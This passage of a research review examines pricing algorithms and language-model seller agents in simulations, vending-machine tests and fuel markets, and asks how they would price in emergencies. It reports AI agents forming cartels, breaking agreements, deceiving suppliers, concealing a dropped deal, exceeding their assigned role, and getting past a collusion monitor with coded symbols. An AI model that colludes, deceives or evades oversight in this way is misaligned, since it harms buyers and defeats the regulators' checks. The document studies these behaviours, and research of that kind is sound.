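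The number of prices an algorithm can choose from can change the outcome. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, prices rose 64% of the way to the cartel level when agents had 15 possible prices, but only 23% when they had 200. Calvano and colleagues found a milder effect, with 70% of the extra profit remaining at 100 prices. Part of the gap may arise because Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until their behaviour was stable, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods.

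*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents built on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning agents, but only in some runs. Slow learning can also delay competition. In Bichler and colleagues' market, pairs of agents that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. A firm can do most of the training in a simulated market, but the tests with new partners suggest that little of what an agent learns there about coordination would carry over to an unfamiliar competitor.

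Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, observes that nearly all of this research gives every seller the same algorithm. Markets that mix algorithms may behave differently. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) set a language-model agent against a Q-learning agent, and prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level.

### When demand varies

Calvano and colleagues also let demand rise and fall at random from one period to the next, without showing the agents the change in advance. The agents' share of the extra profit a cartel would earn fell from 85% to 80% with small shocks and to 70% with larger ones. Even the larger shocks were modest. At a price of 1.78, the demand formula implies that the best shock raises total sales by about 12% and the worst cuts them by about 23%.

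The disruption was greater when an extra seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit share fell below 60%, and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. A competitor that sells out and later restocks would look much the same to a pricing agent.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), Calvano and colleagues tested Green and Porter's scenario, in which a seller cannot tell weak demand from a rival's cheating. Each agent chose how much to sell and saw only the market price. The agents still captured 76% of the extra cartel profit, and 72% when demand varied more. A low price set off a temporary price war whether a rival or a fall in demand had caused it. With the larger demand shocks, agents barely reacted to changes among high prices. An evacuation that empties a town could therefore start a price war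 between such agents, but a rush to buy torches would not. The abstract of the journal version (2021) adds the condition that the agents need enough time to complete their learning.

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, let Q-learning agents see whether demand was high or low before they set prices. Agents that put a high weight on future profit mostly charged the same price in both states, well above the competitive level. Agents with a medium weight mostly charged less when demand was high, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory. When only one of the two agents could see demand, its lower prices in booms set off price wars, and prices ended up low in both states. Agents did not usually raise prices in a boom in any of these cases. But adding past demand to the agents' memory changed the usual pattern among those with a high weight on future profit, so this result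 depends on a design choice.

Fewer studies examine changing costs. Ye cites a 2021 simulation by Ballestero in which agents that took turns setting prices colluded even though their costs varied at random.

### A shock the agents never met

In all these studies, the agents encountered the shocks repeatedly during training. No published study appears to have exposed fully trained agents to a sudden, large jump in demand or costs. Calvano and colleagues listed lasting shocks to a single firm's demand or costs among the cases they had not tested. We can only infer how a trained agent would react from how the programs work.

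An agent from the 2020 simulation that has settled at a price of 1.78 and no longer learns has a table of past prices but no information about demand. If demand doubles overnight and the rival's price stays the same, the agent will keep charging 1.78 until stock runs out.

If the agent is still learning but no longer experiments, the formula can make it change its price when profit falls, but not when profit rises. A rush of customers raises profit at the current price, which raises that price's score, so the agent keeps charging it. A slump in demand or a jump in the seller's costs lowers the score, and the agent changes its price once another price has a higher score. Such an agent would hold its price in the rush before a storm and might start changing it after the customers had gone.

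The agents' behaviour becomes hard to predict once a price does move, for instance because a rival's staff override their software. An agent then has to respond to a situation it seldom met in training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the agents' scores for such situations were often still at their starting values or based on a handful of trials. Away from the usual prices, the agents' choices followed no recognisable pattern and had little to do with the most profitable response, so the next price could be higher or lower. In the simulation it could never exceed 1.97, about 2% above the cartel price, because that was the highest price allowed. In a shop, the ceiling is whatever maximum the seller entered, if any.

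More training would eventually correct the table, but the agents that were paired with a new partner needed tens of thousands of periods to adapt. At one price change a minute, 20,000 periods take about two weeks, and many shortages would be over by then.

Ye's agents have separate scores for high and low demand, but none for a demand level that never occurred in training. The programmer must decide in advance which scores the agent should use at such a level. Demand-estimating software has a similar problem because it must extend its estimate to sales figures outside its data.

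### Rules that people and language models choose

A repricing rule is easier to predict than a learning algorithm, because anyone can read what it will do at any price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* tested which rules people choose. In December 2025, 966 participants recruited online competed in pairs. Each pair had one customer per period, who bought from the cheaper seller. Prices ran from 2 to 10 and goods cost nothing to produce, so the competitive price was 2 and the cartel price 10.

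On a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools, each participant chose an opening price, a rule for periods after winning the customer and a rule for periods after losing. Each pair's programs then took turns changing their prices for 50 periods. Pairs played five such rounds, and participants could change their rules only between rounds.

Some participants also saw a warning against price wars, and some of those received further help. The table gives each group's average price and share of tit-for-tat rules, under which a seller who had lost the customer matched the rival's last price.

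| What the seller saw | Average price | Tit-for-tat rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 3.43 | 8% |
| Neutral chatbot adviser | 3.52 | 7% |
| Warning against price wars | 4.13 | 12% |
| Warning and chatbot that favoured cooperation | 4.15 | 7% |
| Warning and menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 23% |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat rule with an opening price of 10 | 5.28 | 40% |

The neutral chatbot made no significant difference, and adding a chatbot to the warning had no further effect. Opening prices accounted for most of the differences between the groups. These differences were no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for the lower opening price in each pair. Two matching rules that both open at 10 stay there for all 50 periods, but if one opens at 4, the other soon drops to 4 and neither price rises again.

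Part of the effect came from competition between sellers who had received the same advice. The one-click group's first-round rules raised the price by 0.63 when they competed against the dashboard-only group's rules, while the two groups' averages differ by 1.85 in the table. The advice still had some effect against the other group's rules, whereas the habits of paired Q-learning agents did not carry over to new opponents.

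The study then gave the dashboard to language models and told them to maximise their own profit. They chose a complete rule before each round, as the human participants had. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people with only the dashboard. The newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, produced higher ones, especially when they could reason at length before answering. GLM-5 with extended reasoning reached the highest average price of any group, human or machine. Most of the models settled on tit-for-tat rules with high opening prices. When different kinds of models competed, the average price was 3.55, about the same as for people, but it rose to 5.20 when both sellers used reasoning models.

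Price-matching rules can also spread a price rise from one shop to another. Suppose two shops sell batteries at €10, each with a rule that always matches the other's price, and one owner raises the price by hand to €15 during a blackout. If the other shop's rule runs next, both shops end up at €15. If the rule at the owner's shop runs first, its price goes back to €10. The other shop would never follow the increase if its rule left the price unchanged whenever it was the cheaper shop.

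### Applying the results to an emergency

Sellers in these markets never run out of stock, so they always have an incentive to undercut each other. That incentive largely disappears in a real shortage, so the studies cannot show how high software would push the price of a scarce good or how buyers would react. The laboratory study had no shortage either, and its single customer bought at any price up to 10.

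The simulations are more informative about the price sellers charge when an emergency begins. Under a 10% cap in the 2020 market, sellers starting at the competitive price of 1.47 could charge at most 1.62. Agents that had learned to charge 1.78 could go up to 1.96, which is above the price a cartel would choose, so the cap would no longer constrain them.

Regulators can test pricing software in ways they cannot test a shopkeeper. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena a pricing program and run it in a copy of its market. Regulators could simulate an emergency by doubling demand, removing a rival or raising the seller's costs, and then record the resulting prices. They would need the seller's actual program, with its price limits and current data, as well as the programs competitors use, since an agent's behaviour can change completely when it faces a new rival.

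## Experiments with language-model agents as sellers

A Q-learning agent may need a million periods to settle on a price, whereas a language-model agent needs no training in the market where it sells. The language-model agent also reads text, including messages from the shop's owner, so its behavior in an emergency may depend on that text as well as on sales figures.

### Two sellers and two prompts

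Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market of the 2020 Q-learning simulation, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.93. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its unit cost, a warning against very high prices, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. Because a language model remembers nothing between calls, each agent wrote itself notes for the next period. Neither agent was told that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

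Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second invited risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level. The first produced much higher prices, some of them above the cartel price, and joint profits close to the most a cartel could earn. Agents given the first version consistently agreed, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the hint about undercutting in the second version changed only what agents paid attention to. A shop owner who writes the first version is just being careful, and neither version mentions cooperating with a rival.

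The agents got there quickly. At one price change every five minutes, 300 periods take 25 hours.

Their notes partly explain this. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it chose a price, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with one sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and let it choose the next price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

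The notes therefore influence the price, and concern about price wars is one cause of the high prices. The measured effect is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices. It was larger for agents with the second version (0.058) than for those with the first (0.020), which suggests that the first group already avoided price cuts without writing about it.

The agents also punished price cuts only mildly. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first version charged about one cent less in the next period, and an agent with the second charged about a fifth of a cent less. Q-learning agents in the same market responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own price 13%.

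GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2. They also asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller into collusion, and it said no. A merchant who relied on that answer in good faith could still end up charging close to the cartel price.

### What the agent sees

Calling a language model for every price change costs money, so a seller of cheap goods may want to call it less often. Bichler and colleagues compared Fish and colleagues' set-up with a cheaper one, in which the seller calls the model only every 25 or 50 periods and shows it a summary of the seller's own results, without the rival's prices. The model returns a probability for each price on a list, and ordinary software draws the actual prices from those probabilities.

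In a market for identical goods, where everyone buys from the seller with the lower price, buyers got 15% of the gains from trade when both sellers were agents with the full price history, and 95% when both were agents of the cheaper kind.

Bichler and colleagues then returned to the market from the 2020 simulation and changed the features one at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the cartel level. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary each removed about half of the increase over the competitive price. Making all the changes together left 13% of that increase. Each version had only five runs, and some varied widely, so the ranking of the features is more reliable than the exact figures.

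Hiding rivals' prices is still an uncertain remedy. In one run, an agent with the full history faced an agent that could see only its own sales and profits. The first repeatedly returned to a price near the permitted maximum of 0.36, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The market price averaged 0.26, well above the competitive level, and the agent with less information took 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods. When that agent could see its rival's prices, it charged either the maximum or one step less, and the market price averaged 0.356.

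Sellers may want language-model agents even where the agents do not raise prices. Against each of four standard learning programs, the cheaper kind of agent earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting the programs while they were still experimenting.

Another single run paired the full-history agent with a simple repricing rule that raises its price one step after a period with a sale and lowers it one step after a period without a sale. From the third period on, the agent copied the rule's price exactly. The two split the customers, so the rule made sales every period and kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum price in period 21. In a shortage, this rule would keep raising its price even without a competitor matching it, because a shop that sells everything it stocks never has a period without a sale.

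### Sellers with different agents

Competing shops are unlikely to use the same model with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested how differences between two sellers affected prices, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

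Markups also fell as the number of sellers rose. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% and five charged 3%. If real markets behaved the same way, a flood that closed two of a town's five shops could raise prices through coordination as well as scarcity. Stock levels would again be the way to tell the two apart.

Lee found that the effect of having four sellers depends on which model they use. Lee tested every combination of the cheapest models from four companies in four-seller markets, running each 20 times for 200 periods. Markets with four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none because their prices gradually rose above the cartel price, where customers began to leave.

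Mixing the models did not generally lower profits, though markets with one seller of each model had significantly lower profits than the average of the single-model markets. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets because Gemini opened with the highest price, while those that included Claude were less collusive than expected because Claude opened lower and cut its price when its rivals did. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling.

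Gemini led the price increase but gained little from it. In mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's competitors priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. An inspector who pursued the seller with the highest price after a storm could therefore catch the one that led the increase and miss others that had made more money from it.

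### Attempts to bring the price down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tried three remedies. The first was a sentence in the instructions warning that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a hidden penalty, whose formula the agents never learned. Each period, the simulated regulator set a probability of detection that rose with the average market price, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharge and subtracted the result from the profit shown to the agent. The third was an additional seller that posted random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

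The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods.

| Remedy | Instructions stressing profitability | Instructions mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning about monitoring | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and about 1.38 in the last. Each figure is an average of only seven runs, but the order is plausible because a warning leaves the profit from high prices in place, a penalty reduces it, and a third seller takes away customers.

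Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Lee cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a ban written into the prompt did not.

The two stronger remedies, a hidden penalty and an extra seller, would be hard to use in an emergency. An agent learns about the penalty only from its falling profits, and the results come from the end of a 300-period run, which would last more than 12 days at one price change an hour. A town with flooded roads cannot get an extra seller.

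### Buyers in need

None of these markets had a shortage or a buyer in need. The experiment closest to an emergency is a simulated auction in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded an unnamed heavy metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round, and the sellers could message each other.

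In some sessions, the sellers' instructions ended with a message from their chief executive. He reminded them that "the buyers need our materials" and that stock was limited. He added that management was scoring them on their average trade price and would decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins.

Sellers who received this message started with higher asking prices and lowered them more slowly. The average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26. Their total profit fell from about $451 to $378, although the ranges of the two estimates overlap widely. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests that they sold roughly 23 lots instead of 43, out of a possible 150. The shortage existed only in the message, because the auction rules allowed each seller to trade a lot in every round. The sellers still had goods and were holding out for a higher price, as the cartel does in the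 canister example.

The message combines several kinds of pressure, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test the buyers' need separately from the scoring or the threat. We therefore cannot tell from the result whether an agent raises its price because it reads that people need the goods. Still, a few sentences from the owner can move the price by $6 in a market where the whole gain from a trade is $20.

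Other sessions added a regulator. The sellers read that they would lose their licences if they colluded, and a second model scored their messages for signs of collusion. After giving the highest score, it cut every message to five characters. Some sellers then sent signs such as "~" or "↓", which the others could read as "hold the price" or "go lower". With the regulator alone, the average price fell to $86.24. With both the regulator and the chief executive's threatening message, it was $96.16, practically the same as with the message alone.

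An emergency can also remove competitors. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five language-model firms selling the same product for 365 days, with each customer buying from the cheapest of three firms picked at random. All results are averages of three runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut one another until 87% were bankrupt, and the survivor charged 3.42 times its unit cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt and prices reached 3.69 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt and prices settled at 1.94 times cost.

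Competition law would do little to limit the price charged by the only remaining seller. An anti-gouging law would apply in an emergency, but its baseline, the pre-emergency price, could be misleading. If the storm struck during the price war, the legal maximum might be lower than the cost of the goods, and the last open shop would need a cost defence to sell without a loss.

### The vending machine simulations

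In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The model orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In a second version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

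In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement in this second version, with prices of $2.50 and $3. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3. When one competitor ran out of stock, the model sold it goods at mark-ups of 22% to 75%, according to Claude World, a website for users of Anthropic's tools.

That sale is the closest these experiments come to price gouging, because the seller knew the buyer's shelves were empty. But the buyer was a competing business, no law limited the price, and there is no evidence of what the seller would have charged a competitor that was not in trouble for the same goods. A mark-up over cost is also different from an increase over a baseline price.

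Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in June between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every price agreement, Opus 4.8 accepted some of its offers, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In separate internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude. Part of the gap may come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails, although the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

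In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement and noted that this could pass as "market stabilization". *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down offers to collude, but Andon Labs thinks the model did so mostly for fear of consequences. In one case, the model wrote that collusion was "risky and probably against the rules".

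The July test included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each paid $1.50 per drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same TechCrunch report, describes what followed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it then matched Sol's price. Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine. The management answered every message with the same noncommittal sentence and never intervened.

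Rotemberg and Saloner describe this temptation to undercut an agreed price when demand is high. It would fade if the machines were nearly empty, because a seller with little stock gains little by undercutting, so an agreement like this one could last longer in a shortage than it did under ordinary conditions.

Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. It also started wholesaling, although nobody had asked it to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. In a shortage, a seller with spare stock could use the same offer to control what nearby shops charge.

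Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion in four games among three newer models. All three still deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for.

The results changed from one model release to the next within a few months, so findings about one version are weak evidence about the next. The simulation also rewards only money, and the models sometimes recognised that it was a simulation. Opus 5 and its rivals might behave better in a real shop, where refunds and lawsuits exist. Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted by TechFeed, responds that nobody has shown whether a model can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

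### Judging the snow shovel

Language models can identify an unfair price when asked. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 the snow-shovel question from the 1986 fairness survey. He varied the new price from $16 to $100 and told the model to answer as someone with a given political outlook, from socialist to libertarian. Larger increases got worse ratings, and right-leaning characters rated them less harshly than left-leaning ones.

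The answers resemble human opinion, but they vary with the character the prompt specifies. Horton's model was also judging someone else's price and had nothing to gain from it. Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and then considered proposing it. ChatGPT responded that it would not help sellers collude, but GPT-4 agents charged prices above the competitive level. Asking a pricing agent whether it would exploit a storm is therefore a poor test of what it would charge.

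### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested language-model sellers in a declared emergency with a price limit in force. Such an experiment would not be hard to run using the canister town as the market, because its competitive and cartel prices are known for each situation.

Six agents would each run one shop for 200 periods. Demand would be normal for the first 100 periods, jump for the next 50 and return to normal for the last 50. During the emergency, the shops could together supply 60 canisters a day in half of the runs and 120 in the other half. The runs with 120 canisters are needed because a cartel's price differs from the competitive price only when the shops have spare stock.

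The agents would also receive different information about the law:

- **No law.** The agents see only sales, prices and stock.
- **A law to apply.** The standing instructions contain a statute that limits increases to 10% over the price before an emergency, and the declaration arrives later as a news item.
- **A law with the answer.** The agents receive the same text, plus the maximum legal price for each day.

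In the second version, the agent has to notice that the declaration has brought the law into force, find the baseline price in its own records and work out the limit. If agents obeyed the law in the third version but broke it in the second, the problem would be in applying the rule, which the seller could fix with a few lines of ordinary code. If they broke it in both, they would be putting the instruction to maximise profit ahead of the law, as agents in the auction put the chief executive's message ahead of the regulator's threat.

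Finally, half of the runs would include a message saying that households need the canisters and stock is limited, with no scores or threats. This would isolate the part of the auction message that an emergency adds.

This makes 12 combinations. With 20 runs of each, the experiment would need 288,000 calls to a model, compared with 176,000 in Lee's study. The main results would be the share of canisters sold above the legal maximum, the number of periods between the declaration and the first legal price, the number of canisters left unsold, and how quickly prices fell once demand returned to normal.

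Unsold canisters would matter most if the researchers added a version in which the shop's software refuses any price above the limit. Agents could not then break the price rule, but they could still hold stock back until the emergency ended, or sell to a competitor on conditions, as Opus 5 tried to do. A last variation could raise the wholesale price from €10 to €14 during the emergency and require a written reason for every price above the limit. The researchers would know the true costs, so they could check whether an agent's cost defence was honest, which is worth doing given the invented supplier quotes in the vending machine tests.

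## Field data: pricing software in retail and the 2026 fuel price shock

Researchers studying real markets have to infer the competitive price from posted prices, whereas in experiments they know it because they wrote the demand formula. They usually also have to infer from the same data which sellers use pricing software, because outsiders cannot see this. Petrol suits this work well because stations sell nearly identical products, compete with a few identifiable neighbours, and in some countries must report their prices to the government. Petrol stations also went through a crisis when oil prices rose after the Iran war began on 28 February 2026.

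### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change to its competition authority almost immediately. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software, which became widely available to German stations in 2017. No register shows which stations bought it, so they inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. For each station they measured how often the price changed in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly the station reacted when a nearby rival changed its price. They then searched each measure for a structural break, an abrupt and lasting change in the station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures had breaks at about the same time. According to *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021), about 20% of some 16,000 stations showed signs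 of algorithmic pricing.

A station may buy pricing software because its local market is already changing, which would bias a simple comparison of its margins before and after adoption. Assad and colleagues therefore looked at whether the rest of the station's brand had adopted the software. If head office rolls it out across hundreds of sites, its reasons probably have little to do with competition in any one station's local market.

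Margins rose at adopting stations with local competitors and stayed the same at those without. In places with two stations, they rose only where both had adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) gives the increase for such pairs as 28%. Economides quotes 38%, and an average of 15% for all adopters, in *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the complaint in a Californian lawsuit discussed below. The figures may differ because the study circulated for several years before its final version appeared.

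The result for isolated stations is the most informative. If the software only forecast demand better, it should have helped stations without rivals too. It did not, so the gain at the other stations probably came from weaker competition.

A simple calculation shows why it might take two adopters. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500. One cuts its price by a cent. If its rival takes a day to notice, the first station might sell 6,000 litres at a margin of 9 cents and earn €540. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the first station sells its usual 5,000 litres and earns €450. A station with the software can therefore still profit from undercutting a slower neighbour, but not one that also has the software.

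Assad and colleagues also found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. If the programs had simply been matching each other's prices, margins should have risen much sooner. The delay suggests that either the programs or the managers who configured them had to learn that price cuts were unprofitable.

The main weakness is that adoption is inferred, so a chain that moved pricing decisions from station managers to head office could be mistaken for one that bought software. Checking for changes across the whole brand does not help, because such a reorganisation would also affect every site. The study also cannot identify which program a station used. Many adopters may simply have used repricing rules, as Friberg found in Sweden. Nor do the data show whether two neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, which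 matters a great deal to a court.

A Danish case offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. About a quarter of the country's retail fuel market switched to a pricing algorithm and then raised margins by 5%, according to an account by the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke cited in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of that increase the software caused.

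### Online shops and Amazon sellers

Brown and MacKay's study of allergy medicine, whose numbers appear in the section on economic theory, seems to contradict the German result. They estimated that prices rise when one retailer reprices faster than another, but in Germany, adoption by only one station in a pair had no effect. The gap in speed may explain the difference. Some of the online retailers changed prices hourly and others weekly, while German stations without software already changed prices several times a day, so a neighbour with software had a much smaller lead. The studies also used different methods. Assad and colleagues compared stations before and after a change, while Brown and MacKay relied on a simulation.

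Amazon is a third setting, where many sellers offer the same product. Most sales go to the seller Amazon features on the product page, and a low price is the surest way to be featured. Musolff (2022) studied these sellers using detailed price records from a company that supplies repricing tools. Many sellers used rules that undercut the cheapest rival by a small amount. When two sellers use such rules, the price falls until one of them reaches its minimum.

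To counter this, some sellers used a rule that raised the price sharply at regular times, usually at night when few people were shopping. A rival's undercutting rule then raised its own price to just below the new one, and by morning both sellers were charging more. The seller who raised the price first lost few sales. Lee describes the pattern as consistent with tacit collusion.

The sellers in the data were customers of one company, so they may not be typical of the marketplace. If prices start falling again each morning, sellers are still competing for most of the day, and the average price over the whole cycle could be higher or lower than if they set prices by hand. Either way, an undercutting rule can spread a price rise during a blackout, much as a price-matching rule can.

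The three studies show how pricing software affected margins in calm markets between about 2016 and 2019. None of them includes a large shock to costs or supply.

### The 2026 oil shock and the regulators

The war affected petrol stations mainly by raising their costs. Crude oil cost about 70% more in euros by early May than in March, according to the Dutch competition authority, ACM. Stations generally still had fuel to sell, whereas in the canister town's blackout the price rose because shops ran out. A station's margin is the difference between what it pays for fuel and what it charges. When costs rise but supply lasts, a seller who adds the higher cost to the old margin is charging the price competition would produce. Any wider margin needs another explanation, so regulators looked mainly at margins.

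The CCPC (2026), Ireland's competition and consumer regulator, reported first. The government had asked the public to report high prices, and the regulator received more than 900 complaints from the week of 2 March. It found no breach of the law, concluding that higher wholesale costs had driven the increases and that the markets for road fuel and heating oil were reasonably competitive. Fewer than 5% of the complaints raised specific consumer protection problems, all with suppliers of heating oil. The regulator explained that complaints about price alone could not show a breach, because the laws it enforces do not control prices in competitive markets. Law Society Gazette's *Fuel-price hikes did not breach law* (2026) quotes a reservation from the regulator's chair, Brian McHugh: "we cannot rule out that individual companies may have benefited".

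The Dutch figures run to 4 May and cover the chain from the oil well to the pump. They showed no sign of a rise in average margins at petrol stations, although margins fluctuated more than before the war. Profits had grown earlier in the chain. Producers sold crude at much higher prices while their costs had probably risen much less, and refineries seemed to earn more on diesel and kerosene but less on petrol.

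Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) published an update in August with data to the end of June. Its earlier monitoring had found higher margins at a minority of retailers in March. Overall, it found no evidence that retailers had actively changed their pricing strategies to take advantage of the crisis. It remained concerned about what it calls passive pricing, in which stations follow their local rivals' prices without trying to undercut them. Most retailers price this way, and the regulator considers it one reason margins have stayed high. Some retailers also did not immediately pass on lower wholesale diesel prices.

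A repricing rule that copies the station across the road automates passive pricing. It needs no new instruction when a war begins, because it applies the same rule to the new prices. The British finding that retailers did not change their strategies is therefore reassuring about deliberate exploitation, but it is little evidence about automated pricing, because a station could have run the same program since 2022 and earned a wide margin throughout.

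Economists use the term "rockets and feathers" for prices that rise quickly when costs rise but fall slowly when costs fall. The Dutch regulator had documented this pattern in 2024, before the war, but could not test for it in May because oil had not yet become much cheaper. In Britain, petrol fell 16p a litre in November, the largest monthly fall the motoring organisation RAC has recorded since 2000, but pump prices stayed above their pre-war level (Young, 2026, *Petrol prices fall 16p in November in biggest monthly drop on record*).

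A record fall can still be slow if wholesale prices fell further or earlier. Figures from another motoring organisation, the AA, suggest that the speed varied. Armitage reported in mid-November, in *Petrol prices are down 10p but you can save far more*, that supermarkets lagged behind rural forecourts. This counts slightly against the idea that frequent repricing brings quicker cuts, since the British regulator notes that smaller and rural sites tend to change their prices less often. But nobody has published which of these stations use software.

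Only the Dutch regulator announced work on pricing software itself, an exploratory study of how companies in the fuel chain use it. It presented the study as part of its plan to examine how price falls reach drivers once oil becomes cheaper. The British regulator promised a fuller review in the autumn, covering retailers' pricing strategies, the timing of price cuts and local differences. The Irish findings concern wholesale costs, margins and complaints. None of the three announcements gives the number of stations that use pricing software, and without that number it is hard to connect any margin to the software.

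Britain may soon have better data. A scheme called Fuel Finder requires stations to report their prices to a public database, and those registered account for an estimated 99% of road fuel sold. Researchers could use the database to repeat the German study, but the grace period for registration ended only in April, so it probably lacks a complete record from before the war. The scheme helps drivers find a cheap station, but it could also help competing stations' software match a price cut before many drivers have seen it.

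### The lawsuit over Kalibrate's software

On 22 June 2026, three Californian drivers sued the software company Kalibrate and a group of fuel retailers in federal court in Sacramento. The retailers include Marathon, BP, Circle K, 7-Eleven and its subsidiary Speedway, EG America, Walmart and Albertsons. Together they run more than 1,700 stations in the state, according to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026). The drivers want to represent everyone who has bought petrol at the retailers' Kalibrate-priced stations in California since June 2022. They claim damages under the state's antitrust law, which since January has expressly covered common pricing algorithms.

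Kalibrate Fuel Pricing connects to a station's pumps and price signs. According to the drivers, retailers supply it with past and planned costs, sales volumes and margins. The program estimates how the station's price and its rivals' prices will affect volume, then picks a price that meets the retailer's target margin. A company diagram shows 80% of price changes going straight to the pumps and 20% going to a person for review. The company has advertised that customers leave as much as 90% of their decisions to the program.

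The drivers mainly allege that the program pools confidential data from competing stations and that it helps stations raise prices together. To support the first claim, they cite Kalibrate's promise of "complete visibility on your competitors" and describe product demonstrations in which the company allegedly showed prospective customers how much fuel rival stations had sold. For the second, they point to an option in the program's interface to "follow restoration", where a restoration is a large price rise by nearly all the stations in an area at about the same time. They also quote marketing texts in which Kalibrate warned retailers against a "race to the bottom" when oil prices fall and said that a price cut could set off a "downward spiral".

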